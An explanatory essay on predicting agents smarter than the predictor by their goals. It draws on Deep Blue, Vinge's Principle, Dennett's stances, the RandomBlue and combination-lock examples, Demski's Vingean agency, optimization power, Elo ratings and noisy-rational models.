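# Predicting agents smarter than the predictor by their goals

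## What does it mean to predict an agent smarter than you?

Goal-based prediction means forecasting what an agent will bring about from what it wants and how capable it is, without any account of how it thinks. An agent is any system that people can usefully describe as choosing actions to reach goals, such as a person or a chess program. A goal is an outcome that the agent's choices tend to produce. The predictor is the person or system that makes the forecast. People routinely predict one another from their goals, but the method matters most when the agent is smarter than the predictor, because the predictor is then unlikely to work out the agent's plans in advance. Philosophers of mind described the method in the early 1970s. AI safety researchers took it up later because they expect to deal with machines whose plans no human could have thought of.

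Their usual example is Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer. According to IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*, the machine lost a six-game match to the world champion Garry Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996, won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Its makers were far weaker players. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview with Horgan three weeks after the first match, the programmer Joseph Hoane said that any cheap commercial chess program could beat him easily. Murray Campbell, the team's strongest player, said it was hard to explain why Deep Blue had made certain moves in the game it won, because the search had covered about 20 billion moves. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu added that the team could see only one line of the search.

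So the team struggled to explain Deep Blue's moves afterwards, let alone foresee them. But the programmers understood the criterion by which Deep Blue chose its moves, as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, points out. They knew before a game began that it would steer towards positions that counted as wins for it.

### Vinge's Principle

The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and the idea comes from a rejection letter he received. Early in his career, Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence. He never wrote the sequel he considered the important story, about the first human to get the same treatment. He once tried a similar story and sent it to the magazine editor John Campbell (not the Campbell on the Deep Blue team). LessWrong's *Vinge's Law* reproduces Vinge's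 recollection of the reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge concluded from this that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also liked a television episode that avoided the problem by making the superman senile. More broadly, he thought that extrapolation from the present breaks down once a writer tries to imagine minds greater than human ones, and he called that point a singularity. In a later essay, *Technological Singularity*, he described science-fiction writers as coming up against "an opaque wall across the future".

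Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, condensed the advice to novelists into what he called Vinge's Law: characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. An author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too. Authors can cheat a little, though. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, which makes it much easier to fake a fast mind than a deep one.

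Vinge's Principle is the same claim about real agents. You cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since you would then be as smart as it is. For example, if you play chess worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all of its moves, because you could then match its play by making the move you predicted for it in each position.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult already knows a best reply to every move, so no machine can find a better one. The claim is also only about predicting moves exactly. A club player will correctly guess many of a grandmaster's moves, such as forced recaptures, and the Principle only rules out guessing so reliably that the club player could play at the grandmaster's level.

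A reader of the Arbital entry questioned its proviso about machine aid, asking whether somebody could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get the exact move. In principle they could. That would be a detailed simulation, a prediction made by reproducing the agent's reasoning step by step. But a person who checked one position every second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to get through a single second of Deep Blue's work, and over six hundred years for a search of 20 billion positions. Even then the answer might be wrong. Hsu told Horgan that the parallel search had some randomness, so the same program on the same hardware could behave differently when restarted from the same position.

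The reader had a better point about what "smarter" means: Deep Blue may only be faster than a person, since a person with enough paper could do the same calculations. Even so, that person would have to do all of Deep Blue's work to find its move, and would finish centuries after the game ended. When a move has to be predicted before it happens, a large enough gap in speed is as much of an obstacle as a gap in depth.

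Vinge wrote that past the singularity the world "will pass beyond our understanding". Vingean uncertainty, which is named after him, is a more limited idea. It means being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being confident of their outcome. The more highly you rate a chess program, the less you trust your guess at its next move and the more you expect it to win. Both changes follow from your belief about its strength. You can expect the win without knowing the moves because the program chooses its moves in order to win.

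Anyone who knows the rules of chess can list every legal move, so even a weak player knows that Deep Blue's move will be on the list. Outside games, there is often no such list. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. This person would not have thought of the design, and might not recognise it as a way to cool a room even after studying it, because it relies on facts about the world that nobody had yet discovered. Predictors in that position can't assign probabilities to all of the agent's options, because they have no concept of some of them. They could still predict that the room will get cooler, and check whether it does.

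### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), a quarter of a century before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He identified three strategies, which he called stances.

An opponent who takes the physical stance applies the laws of nature to the actual state of the hardware, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine types its move. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be pointless and enormously laborious in practice. The physical stance is still irreplaceable for predicting breakdowns. If the machine isn't plugged in, you can't predict from its program that nothing will happen.

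In the design stance, the opponent ignores the physics and makes a forecast by following the program's instructions. The opponent assumes that every part does its job, and the forecast comes true if they all do. People take the design stance towards most machinery, as when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of.

An opponent who takes the intentional stance ignores the program as well. ("Intentional" is a philosopher's term for states that are about something, such as belief and desire, and does not mean "deliberate".) The opponent credits the machine with information, such as where the pieces stand, and with goals, such as checkmate and the capture of material. The opponent then assumes that the machine is well designed to reach those goals, and works out the most rational move.

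Dennett did not think that predicting a computer by its goals requires settling whether it really has beliefs. The choice of stance is practical, and different people can take different stances toward the same machine. Its opponent takes the intentional stance, someone rewriting its program takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. The intentional stance does require that the system be well suited to its goals. Natural selection gives some reason to think that living things are. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, someone who has never studied mice can predict that it will go toward the cheese.

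Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. By IBM's account, the programs of the 1970s won some amateur tournaments but came nowhere near a grandmaster. So a system can be too large and complex for its makers to follow without being smarter than they are. The intentional stance was already the most practical way to predict programs that a good human player could beat.

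Dennett acknowledged that predictions from the intentional stance can be unreliable. A person playing against a computer may be wrong about its goals or what information it has, the goals may not determine one best move, or the person may be worse than the computer at finding the best move. This last difficulty is essentially Vinge's Principle. To predict a rational agent's move by asking what would be rational, the predictor has to solve the agent's problem, and a weaker predictor will often get a different and worse answer.

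Another of Dennett's examples suggests that assuming an agent is rational can help you predict the outcome even when you can't predict what the agent will do. He wrote that if you asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would have bet on it, because mathematicians are able to get the answer right and want to. If the problem were instead routine for mathematicians but beyond you, you could no longer say what they would answer, but you could still bet that most of them would answer correctly, for the same reason.

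### Putting yourself in the other's place

Most people would say that they predict others by imagining what they would do themselves. Philosophers have developed this idea into a theory of how people read minds, called simulation theory, which took its modern form in separate 1986 papers by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains it with chess. To guess my opponent's next move, I pretend to have her beliefs about the position and her wish to win. I feed these pretend states into my own decision-making process, running it "off-line" so that I don't act on the result. I then attribute the resulting decision to her.

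Simulation is attractive because I need no theory of psychology to do it. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two approaches to ways of predicting how an aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate from aerodynamics, or can build a model and watch what it does. In simulation theory, my own mind is the model. Dennett objected that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do in a high wind, his answer would depend entirely on what he knew about physics, and that pretending to be another person should be no different. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that people are not like bridges. A simulator who resembles the target in the relevant ways can let the process run without a theory of it, and needs a theory only when the target is of a very different kind.

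This reply works for ordinary people predicting each other, who were the subject of the debate. It also shows why the method gives out when the other party is much smarter. A novice who imagines herself in Kasparov's chair can supply his position on the board and his desire to win, but it is her own chess ability that turns these into a move, and the result is a novice's move. Pretending harder doesn't help. The failure is also lopsided. A grandmaster can often guess a beginner's blunder by deliberately overlooking things, whereas the beginner has nothing to add that would turn her guess into a grandmaster's. (Mental simulation in this sense is different from the detailed simulation of the pencil-and-paper case, which reproduces the agent's own reasoning and so gives the agent's own answer, if the predictor can afford it.)

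### What does it mean to believe that Kasparov is brilliant?

If none of these methods lets a weak player predict Kasparov's moves, believing that Kasparov is a brilliant player may not help that person predict anything. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) sharpens the puzzle by comparing Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell the two apart by their play. His best guess for either man's next move is whatever move looks best to Yudkowsky himself, so he would guess the same move for both in every position. What, then, does he believe about Kasparov that he doesn't believe about Mr. G?

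He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. He sorts all possible final positions into wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G, and puts more of his probability on the first group. The more highly he rates Kasparov, the more probability he puts there. Each group is enormous and vague, but the belief still has content because a vast number of final positions would count against it.

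His second example involves no contest. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident enough of arriving to rely on the ride to catch a flight. He doesn't need to know where in the city the drive began, only that his friend wants him to make the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the roads.

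Several readers of the original post found this unremarkable. One pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C lets you predict a room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, and said that predicting Kasparov or the driver is the same sort of thing. Another gave the example of a pinball, whose path is hard to calculate even though everybody knows it will end up in the hole, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. The thermostat comparison is a good one, and a thermostat minimally fits the definition of an agent, since it has a target and changes what it does to hold it. The pinball does not fit the definition because, as a third reader replied about gravity, water never flows uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. A chess player does accept a temporary loss of this kind when giving up a queen to force checkmate.

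Yudkowsky has a goal-based model of his friend, which is a coarse description of an agent by what it wants and how capable it is, with no account of its reasoning. Such a model takes little work to use, but it leaves the agent's intelligence unexplained. Dennett compared this to taking out a loan that a theory of the mind would eventually have to repay. A goal-based forecast can also be correct without showing how the agent works inside. A detailed simulation of the driver would predict every turn as well as the destination, but the predictor would need the driver's knowledge of the city and have to do all of the driver's planning.

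The same choice comes up for machines that make forecasts. A world model is the internal account of how the world works that a system uses to answer questions about it. If the world contains agents smarter than the system, the world model has to represent them somehow, and simulating them in detail may take far more computation than the system has. This is a practical problem for designs such as Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that explains and predicts the world without having goals of its own.

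## How can you be surer of the outcome than of the moves?

When one player is much stronger, you can be surer of a game's result than of any single move that player will make, even though your doubts about each move would seem to add up. Arbital explains why, using an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue.

### A player made from your own guesses

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal option. Even if you play badly, your probabilities can be well calibrated, which means that the moves you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time. When Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, for example, you can give each of them 5%. If you know some chess, you can do better by giving more probability to sensible moves and less to moves that seem to throw away a piece.

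RandomBlue chooses its moves at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If you think there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue would move its knight in some position, RandomBlue moves its knight in that position 30% of the time. So in every position you have exactly the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. You still expect to lose to Deep Blue but beat RandomBlue.

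You should beat RandomBlue because it plays worse than you do. You always make the move that looks best to you, whereas RandomBlue makes that move only as often as you think Deep Blue would. Its small chances of a terrible move also add up. Suppose that at each turn you assign a 2% probability to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has a reason for one. Deep Blue will make such a move only if its search favours it, but RandomBlue will make one 2% of the time regardless of merit, so RandomBlue has a 55% chance of making at least one over 40 moves.

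A stronger predictor would produce a stronger RandomBlue. If Kasparov supplied the odds for his own moves, RandomBlue would rarely pick a bad one, and if a predictor knew Deep Blue's every move in advance, RandomBlue would play exactly as Deep Blue does. Deep Blue plays better than your RandomBlue because it can work out things about a position that you can't.

Arbital concludes that beliefs about the consequences of an agent's actions are "not fully contained" in the probabilities for those actions. Your list of moves and odds leaves out how each player's choice relates to the merits of the moves. You think Deep Blue tends to make a move when it is good, whereas you learn nothing about a move's merits from seeing RandomBlue choose it, beyond what you had already put into the odds.

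### The combination lock

A lock is another example of an outcome that is easier to predict than the moves. It opens with a four-digit code, and as far as you can tell every code is equally likely. One person knows the code, and another dials each digit at random. Whichever of them you watch, each digit has a 1-in-10 chance of being a 7, and the earlier digits don't help you guess the later ones. But the person who knows the code will open the lock, while the random dialler has a 1-in-10,000 chance on each try.

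Let C be the code and D the number dialled, so the lock opens if D = C. You assign each value of D probability 1/10,000 for both people. The person who knows the code sets D equal to C, so P(D = C) = 1. The random dialler's D is independent of C, so P(D = C) is the sum over all 10,000 codes of 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, which is 1/10,000. The chances of opening the lock differ only because of how D is related to C.

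You can learn whether someone knows a lock's code by seeing whether the lock opens, but not from the digits they dial alone. If you thought there was only a 1% chance that a stranger knew the code, and the lock opened at the first attempt, you should now be about 99% sure that they knew it. You can infer goals in the same way. Arbital suggests that if there is a short description of what an agent's past actions led to, you can guess that this result was the goal and expect more of the same, without being able to predict the agent's next action. You may even recognise the means before you know the end. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could infer that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

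Researchers who train programs to copy experts have run into the lock problem in practice. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces it to two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone who records many rounds without noting beforehand where the prize is finds that the expert opens each box half the time. A program that imitates the expert by opening each box with probability 1/2 gets the prize only half the time.

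The program can also make a worse mistake, which is to treat its own random pick as if the expert had made it. In its records, the prize was always in the box the expert opened, so it will assign probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it picks. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and trace it to a confusion between two kinds of evidence. The location of the prize causes the expert's choice, so the choice is evidence of the location, and P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1. A random pick doesn't depend on the location, so it is not evidence of it. They write such a pick with a "do", which marks an intervention from outside the usual chain of causes, and P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) stays at 1/2. If the program keeps the two apart and learns only from what it finds in the boxes, then under broad conditions it will come to act like the expert over repeated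 rounds.

Copying how often an expert takes each action can also leave out actions that a less informed player needs. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a game with a tiger behind one door and treasure behind the other, in which the player can listen at the doors before opening one. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. A naive imitator sees the expert open each door half the time, takes this for random choice, and picks a door at random without listening. It scores –45 on average, before any discount for delay.

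### Is the gap only a failure of logic?

Arbital says that the difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue is "only possible" because you lack logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which no real reasoner does. Arbital is right about chess, but the lock is a counterexample to the general claim.

In chess, the moves determine who won. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. Adding up these products for every possible game that ends with your king in checkmate gives the probability that you lose this way, so your move probabilities fix that total. If you could do the sum, you would find that your odds for Deep Blue's moves imply that you will probably beat it, and you would have to change either the odds or your expectation of losing. You never notice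 the conflict because the sum is far too long to do. With 20 legal moves at every turn, a game in which each player makes 40 moves can go about 10<sup>104</sup> ways.

A logically omniscient predictor would have no such conflict. The rules of chess determine which moves win, so the predictor would know those moves and would assign its probability to the ones a player as good as Deep Blue would choose. A RandomBlue that picked its moves with those probabilities would do as well as the predictor expected Deep Blue to do.

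With the lock, you can work out everything that follows from your beliefs. Each of the 10,000 possible sequences has probability 1/10,000 for both people, and you are still sure that one person will open the lock and almost sure that the other won't. Whether a sequence opens the lock depends on the code, which is an empirical fact, so a logically omniscient predictor who hadn't seen the code would be in exactly your position.

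So the gap exists only when the predictor doesn't know some fact that the agent's actions depend on, and that fact can be mathematical or empirical. In the drive to the airport in *Belief in Intelligence*, it is empirical, because the passenger couldn't work out the layout of the streets by reasoning alone. Many real cases involve both kinds. A strong bridge player sees cards that you can't, and also reasons better than you about the cards that everyone can see.

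More computing time would reduce a predictor's ignorance of Deep Blue's moves, but not its ignorance of the lock's code, which someone would have to find out.

### What to conclude from a surprising move

A surprising move should also change your forecast in opposite ways, depending on which chess opponent makes it. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you can assume that it has randomly drawn a bad move and that you'll win sooner than you expected. If Deep Blue makes the same move in the same position, you should expect to lose sooner.

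Arbital's explanation starts from how Deep Blue chooses. It makes the move with the highest estimated value, so when it makes a move you had almost ruled out, its estimate for that move was higher than its estimate for the one you expected. Perhaps the move you expected was worse than you thought. But the unlikely move had to come out ahead of every other move as well, and the likeliest reason is that it was much better than you thought. (The best-known surprise of this kind is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol.)

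For example, suppose an agent has two options. Option A wins with probability 0.5. Option B wins with probability 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth. You can't tell which case this is, but the agent can, so it picks B only when B's probability of winning is 0.9, which is 10% of the time. Before it chooses, you forecast its success at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it then picks B, your forecast rises to 0.9.

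Suppose a random player picks B just as often. Its choice is no evidence about the case, so B is worth only its average, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Your forecast starts at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.468 and falls to 0.18 if the player picks B.

| Who chooses | Forecast before the choice | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that can tell which case holds | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A random player that picks B 10% of the time | 0.468 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

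Seeing the expected choice also changes your forecasts. When the informed agent picks A, your forecast drops slightly, because you learn that there was no better alternative. You also learn that B's chance of winning, which you had put at 0.18, is only 0.1. When the random player picks A, your forecast rises slightly, because the player has avoided a probable mistake, but you learn nothing about B.

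In practice you are rarely sure which kind of agent you are facing. Suppose you assign probability p to the agent being able to tell the cases apart, and that otherwise it picks at random, with the same 10% chance of choosing B. Seeing B should then raise your estimate of the agent's chance of success only if p is above 4/9, or about 44%. Below that, the chance that B is a blunder outweighs the chance that the agent has seen a good reason for it.

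Bad players usually make odd choices more often than good ones, so a surprise should also lower your opinion of the player. Suppose you are 80% sure that your opponent is an expert, and that a non-expert would pick B half the time. After B, you should be only 44% sure. In this example the two effects cancel exactly, and your forecast stays at 0.5. You therefore need a good deal of earlier evidence that a player is brilliant before you can take a strange move as a sign of brilliance.

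### Alice, Bob and the cheese

The chess and lock examples involve one narrow skill or one secret. In *Vingean Agency*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski asks what it would be like to see another agent this way in every domain. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as the best plan he can think of would. He can't predict what she'll do, so he can narrow down his expectations only by working out what would help or harm her goals. Demski calls what Bob sees in Alice "Vingean agency".

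Most theories of agency describe an agent by its beliefs as well as its goals, but Bob has little use for a separate record of Alice's beliefs. He doesn't think she is mistaken about anything, so his best guess at what she believes is whatever he believes himself. He can still learn from her actions. If he knows that Alice wants cheese and she turns left, he trusts her judgement enough to conclude directly that there is probably cheese on the left, without first working out what she believes.

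Philosophers call a similar attitude deference. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that you defer to an expert if you would rather make any decision with the expert's opinions than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. Deference can also be limited to some questions. In their example, you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. A chess player's trust in Deep Blue is limited in this way, while Bob trusts Alice on every question.

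An older, stricter theory of deference, called Reflection, requires you to adopt the expert's opinion as soon as you learn it. Dorst and colleagues reject it because it makes deference impossible when the expert might be unsure of deserving it, as sensible experts often are. *Local Trust* illustrates the difference with an Alice who is overconfident when she says 75%. You wouldn't adopt her 75%, but you would still do better to let her decide about a bet than to decide for yourself before hearing her view.

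For example, suppose Alice gives the chance of rain as 0%, 75% or 100%, equally often, and it rains on 0%, 70% and 100% of those days respectively. Bob knows these frequencies and nothing else about tomorrow, so he puts the chance of rain at about 57% and expects Alice's forecast to average about 58%. Although his estimate of her belief differs slightly from his own belief, he should let her decide any bet on rain, because he gains more from her perfect forecasts than he loses from her overconfidence. So Bob may have a reason to keep track of what Alice believes even if he expects her to choose at least as well as he could. He has no such reason only if he also thinks she makes no errors he could correct, a much stronger assumption that Demski's story includes.

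One reader of the post tested that assumption by imagining that Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity. Bob knows Alice believes that time and space are relative, but he has no idea what this means. To predict a physical event, he should still use Newton's physics, even where it contradicts what he knows she believes. The reader concluded that Bob should use a model of Alice's known beliefs to predict what she will do in matters closely related to those beliefs, and his own beliefs to predict everything else.

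Demski replied that one set of beliefs is enough. Bob trusts Alice, so he believes that time and space are relative, even though he can't yet use the idea. Similarly, you expect a car mechanic to open the bonnet and pick up a spanner, though you couldn't say which repair the car needs. You also believe that spanners are often useful for mending cars, so you don't need a separate account of what mechanics believe. Another reader added that Bob could treat Newton's physics as an approximation and try to estimate how inaccurate it might be, which would remove the contradiction.

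Demski then thought of a case that this reply did not cover. Alice starts to write unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard, and Bob can't tell where one equation ends and the next begins. He may notice that she often writes the letter beta, a fact about her habits that he could never have learned by asking himself what would be good to write. Here Bob's best model of Alice's behaviour seems to need something besides his own beliefs and her goals, and Demski ended the reply unsure. But the difficulty affects only Bob's forecast of what she will write, and he can be just as confident as before that her answer will be right.

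Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, raised a more damaging point. You may have seen evidence that the other agent, as far as you know, has not. Its beliefs will then differ predictably from yours, however intelligent it is. It may have inferred the missing fact from some pattern you haven't noticed, but you can't count on that. Even an arbitrarily intelligent AI with no outside information would struggle to work out some things people know about the world.

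Suppose you watched the lock's owner change the code this morning while the person who knows the old code was away. You would expect her to open the lock if you considered only her goal and general competence, but to dial the old code and fail if you also considered her beliefs. Demski's account has room for such cases because it describes a spectrum from an Alice who knows everything Bob knows to an Alice whom Bob can predict completely. Most of the agents people deal with are somewhere in between. They know some things Bob doesn't and don't know some things he does, so Bob needs to ask what they might have missed. In chess the question hardly comes up, because both players can see the whole board.

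### Does it matter that agency depends on the observer?

Demski says that this notion of agency "vanishes if you examine it too closely". If Bob learns more about the world than Alice knows, or gets better at working out the consequences of what he knows, he can predict her actions directly and will no longer see her as a force that somehow reaches its goals. Access to her inner workings would not be enough to let him do this. As one commenter pointed out, an agent's inner workings may be so complicated that the only way to find out what it will do is to run it.

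The standard mathematical accounts of agency start from an agent's choices instead of its goals. In theorems such as Leonard Savage's, the theorist takes as given every choice the agent would make, including choices it will never face. If these choices meet certain consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it had probabilities and utilities (numerical measures of how much it wants each outcome). Demski objects that this approach loses sight of Vingean agency, because someone who already knows all of an agent's choices has nothing left to predict from its goals.

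Another reader could not see why the disappearance was a problem. Someone who sees a helium balloon rise can explain it by the density of gases and Archimedes' principle, or, with enough computing power, follow every molecule and get the same prediction. That does not make density a defective concept, and agency might be the same sort of abstraction. Demski answered that the concern was with expected utility theory, the most developed theory of agency, which makes no empirical predictions and has no clear connection to other ideas about how systems reach goals. One reason might be that it leaves out the observer's uncertainty. Demski compared this to studying the balloon atom by atom and being unable to explain how temperature relates to its inflation, because entropy and heat make no sense without some notion of uncertainty.

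Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that an observer can attribute agency to something only from some point of view. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a choice by the observer. A thermostat stuck at 20°C could count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°C, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out goals like these, the observer needs some further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether the description is useful. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

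*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. It instead sorts systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and holds that genuine agency occurs only in the highest. The objection has some force if the aim is to find out what an agent is. A grandmaster may be able to predict a beginner's every move, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the beginner isn't trying to win.

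The objection matters much less for forecasting. Whatever the observer knows, the person who knows the code opens the lock every time and the random dialler almost never does. If you know the code too, you can also forecast the digits, but your forecast of the result stays the same.

Demski also points out that you can take the less informed view on purpose. Demski understands how ants find the food in a house, and so sees very little Vingean agency in them, but it is still usually easier to assume that they will find it.

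## How is a forecast from goals calculated?

There are several ways to calculate how likely an agent is to get what it wants, and they differ mainly in what you need to know beforehand.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the size of the target that an agent hits. You need the agent's ranking of the possible outcomes, and a baseline, which is a probability distribution over what would happen if nothing were steering. You then take the outcome the agent reached and add up the baseline probability of every outcome it likes at least as much. If the total is p, the agent's optimization power is

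log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits.

An outcome in the top half of the baseline scores at least 1 bit, and each further bit halves that fraction, so 10 bits means the top 1/1,024. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the results of optimization are often extremely improbable. For example, you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

To make a forecast, you use the formula in reverse: if an agent's record suggests it has n bits of optimization power at some kind of task, you predict an outcome from the top 2<sup>-n</sup> of the baseline. Suppose an implausibly good investor has 10 bits, and the yearly returns of randomly chosen portfolios follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The top 1/1,024 begins about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, so you predict a return of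 at least 36%. If the standard deviation were 20 points, you would predict at least 67%. The forecast depends on the far end of the baseline, where you usually have the least data.

The number of bits also depends on whose behaviour you take as the baseline. Opening the four-digit lock at the first attempt is worth 13.3 bits if the baseline is dialling at random, 6.6 bits if it is someone who knows the first two digits, and nothing if it is someone who knows the whole code. Yudkowsky thinks people often assume a fairly intelligent baseline without noticing. A solution you find obvious seems probable to you, so you give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. In 2008 he thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress.

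You therefore have to forecast with the same baseline you used to measure the agent. An author with 10 bits over random strings of letters would write gibberish, because even the best of a thousand random pages is gibberish. If the baseline were professional novelists instead, an author with 10 bits would write a page that only about one in a thousand of their pages could equal.

One of Yudkowsky's readers complained that the measure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem, and took no account of the number of attempts. Someone who knows the code to a six-digit lock does score 19.9 bits, more than someone who knows a four-digit code, without being any more capable. Another reader pointed out that no amount of intelligence helps at fair roulette, so you can't assume that an agent's score in one activity carries over to another. In reply to a similar comment, Yudkowsky said he did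 not equate intelligence with bits in a single domain. He also accepted that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Skill ratings

Chess players have a practical method, which uses other players as the baseline. The Elo system gives each player a rating and converts the difference D between two ratings into the stronger player's expected score. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½, and uses the standard formula

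E = 1/(1 + 10<sup>-D/400</sup>).

A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1/1.1, or 0.91, and one with an 800-point lead has 1/1.01, or 0.99. An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the probability of winning. A score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

The formula doesn't refer to any move, and a player's rating depends only on the results of games and the ratings of the opponents (Regan, 2015, *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*). After an event, the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the size of the adjustment. With K = 10, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. A player whose rating is too high will therefore tend to lose points until the forecasts improve.

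You can also forecast a game between players who have never met, as long as a chain of games connects them. A 400-point rating lead means odds of 10 to 1, so if Ann leads Ben by 400 points and Ben leads Cat by 400, Ann's odds against Cat are 100 to 1. If no games connect two groups of players, even through third parties, nothing fixes one group's ratings relative to the other's, so you can't forecast a game between the groups by subtracting ratings.

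FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a table that differs slightly from the formula. It gives the favourite an expected score of 92% for a lead of 392 to 411 points and 100% for any lead above 735. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 against a player rated 1900, where the table gives the grandmaster 100%. The formula gives 98.7%, which is a better forecast if you think that even a grandmaster occasionally slips. Favourites can also score less than both the table and the formula predict. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in 836 games with a difference of exactly 400 points, the higher-rated players scored 88.2%.

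### The noisy-rational model

To use a rating, you need the agent's record in the same kind of contest. If you know the agent's options instead, you can model how it chooses among them. In the noisy-rational model, the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value to the agent and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(βQ(b)),

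where the sum runs over all the options b. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and as β increases the agent makes the best choice more and more often. If two options have winning chances of 0.5 and 0.4, an agent with β = 10 picks the better one 73% of the time.

It is hard to know which values to use. If you use your own estimates, you repeat the RandomBlue mistake. In the earlier example, option A wins with probability 0.5, and option B usually wins with probability 0.1 but, one time in ten, with probability 0.9. Only the agent knows which probability applies to B, so you use the average, 0.18. With β = 10, the model then gives a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>3.2</sup>), or 0.04, that the agent chooses B, and you forecast success with probability 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.18 = 0.487.

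Raising β moves the forecast closer to 0.5 but never above it, because a perfectly rational agent with your estimates would do what you would do. So however smart you believe the agent is, you will still predict that it does no better than you.

The repair is to treat the true values as unknown. For each set of values q that you think possible, work out how the agent would choose if q were correct, and how often it would then succeed. Then average the results, weighting each by the probability of q:

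P(success) = Σ<sub>q</sub> P(q) Σ<sub>a</sub> P(a | q) q(a).

When B is bad, the agent picks it 1.8% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.493. When B is good, the agent picks it 98.2% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.893. The forecast is 0.9 × 0.493 + 0.1 × 0.893 = 0.533. If you then see the agent pick B, your forecast rises to 0.79, instead of dropping to 0.18 as it does in the unrepaired model.

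| β | Forecast with your own estimates | Forecast with unknown values | After B, with your own estimates | After B, with unknown values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.533 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| No limit (always the best option) | 0.50 | 0.54 | B never happens | 0.90 |

You have to average the choices and the results together. Averaging the choices alone would give the correct probability, 11.4%, that an agent with β = 10 picks B. But multiplying that figure by B's average value would give a forecast of 0.463, which repeats the RandomBlue mistake even though every action's probability is right.

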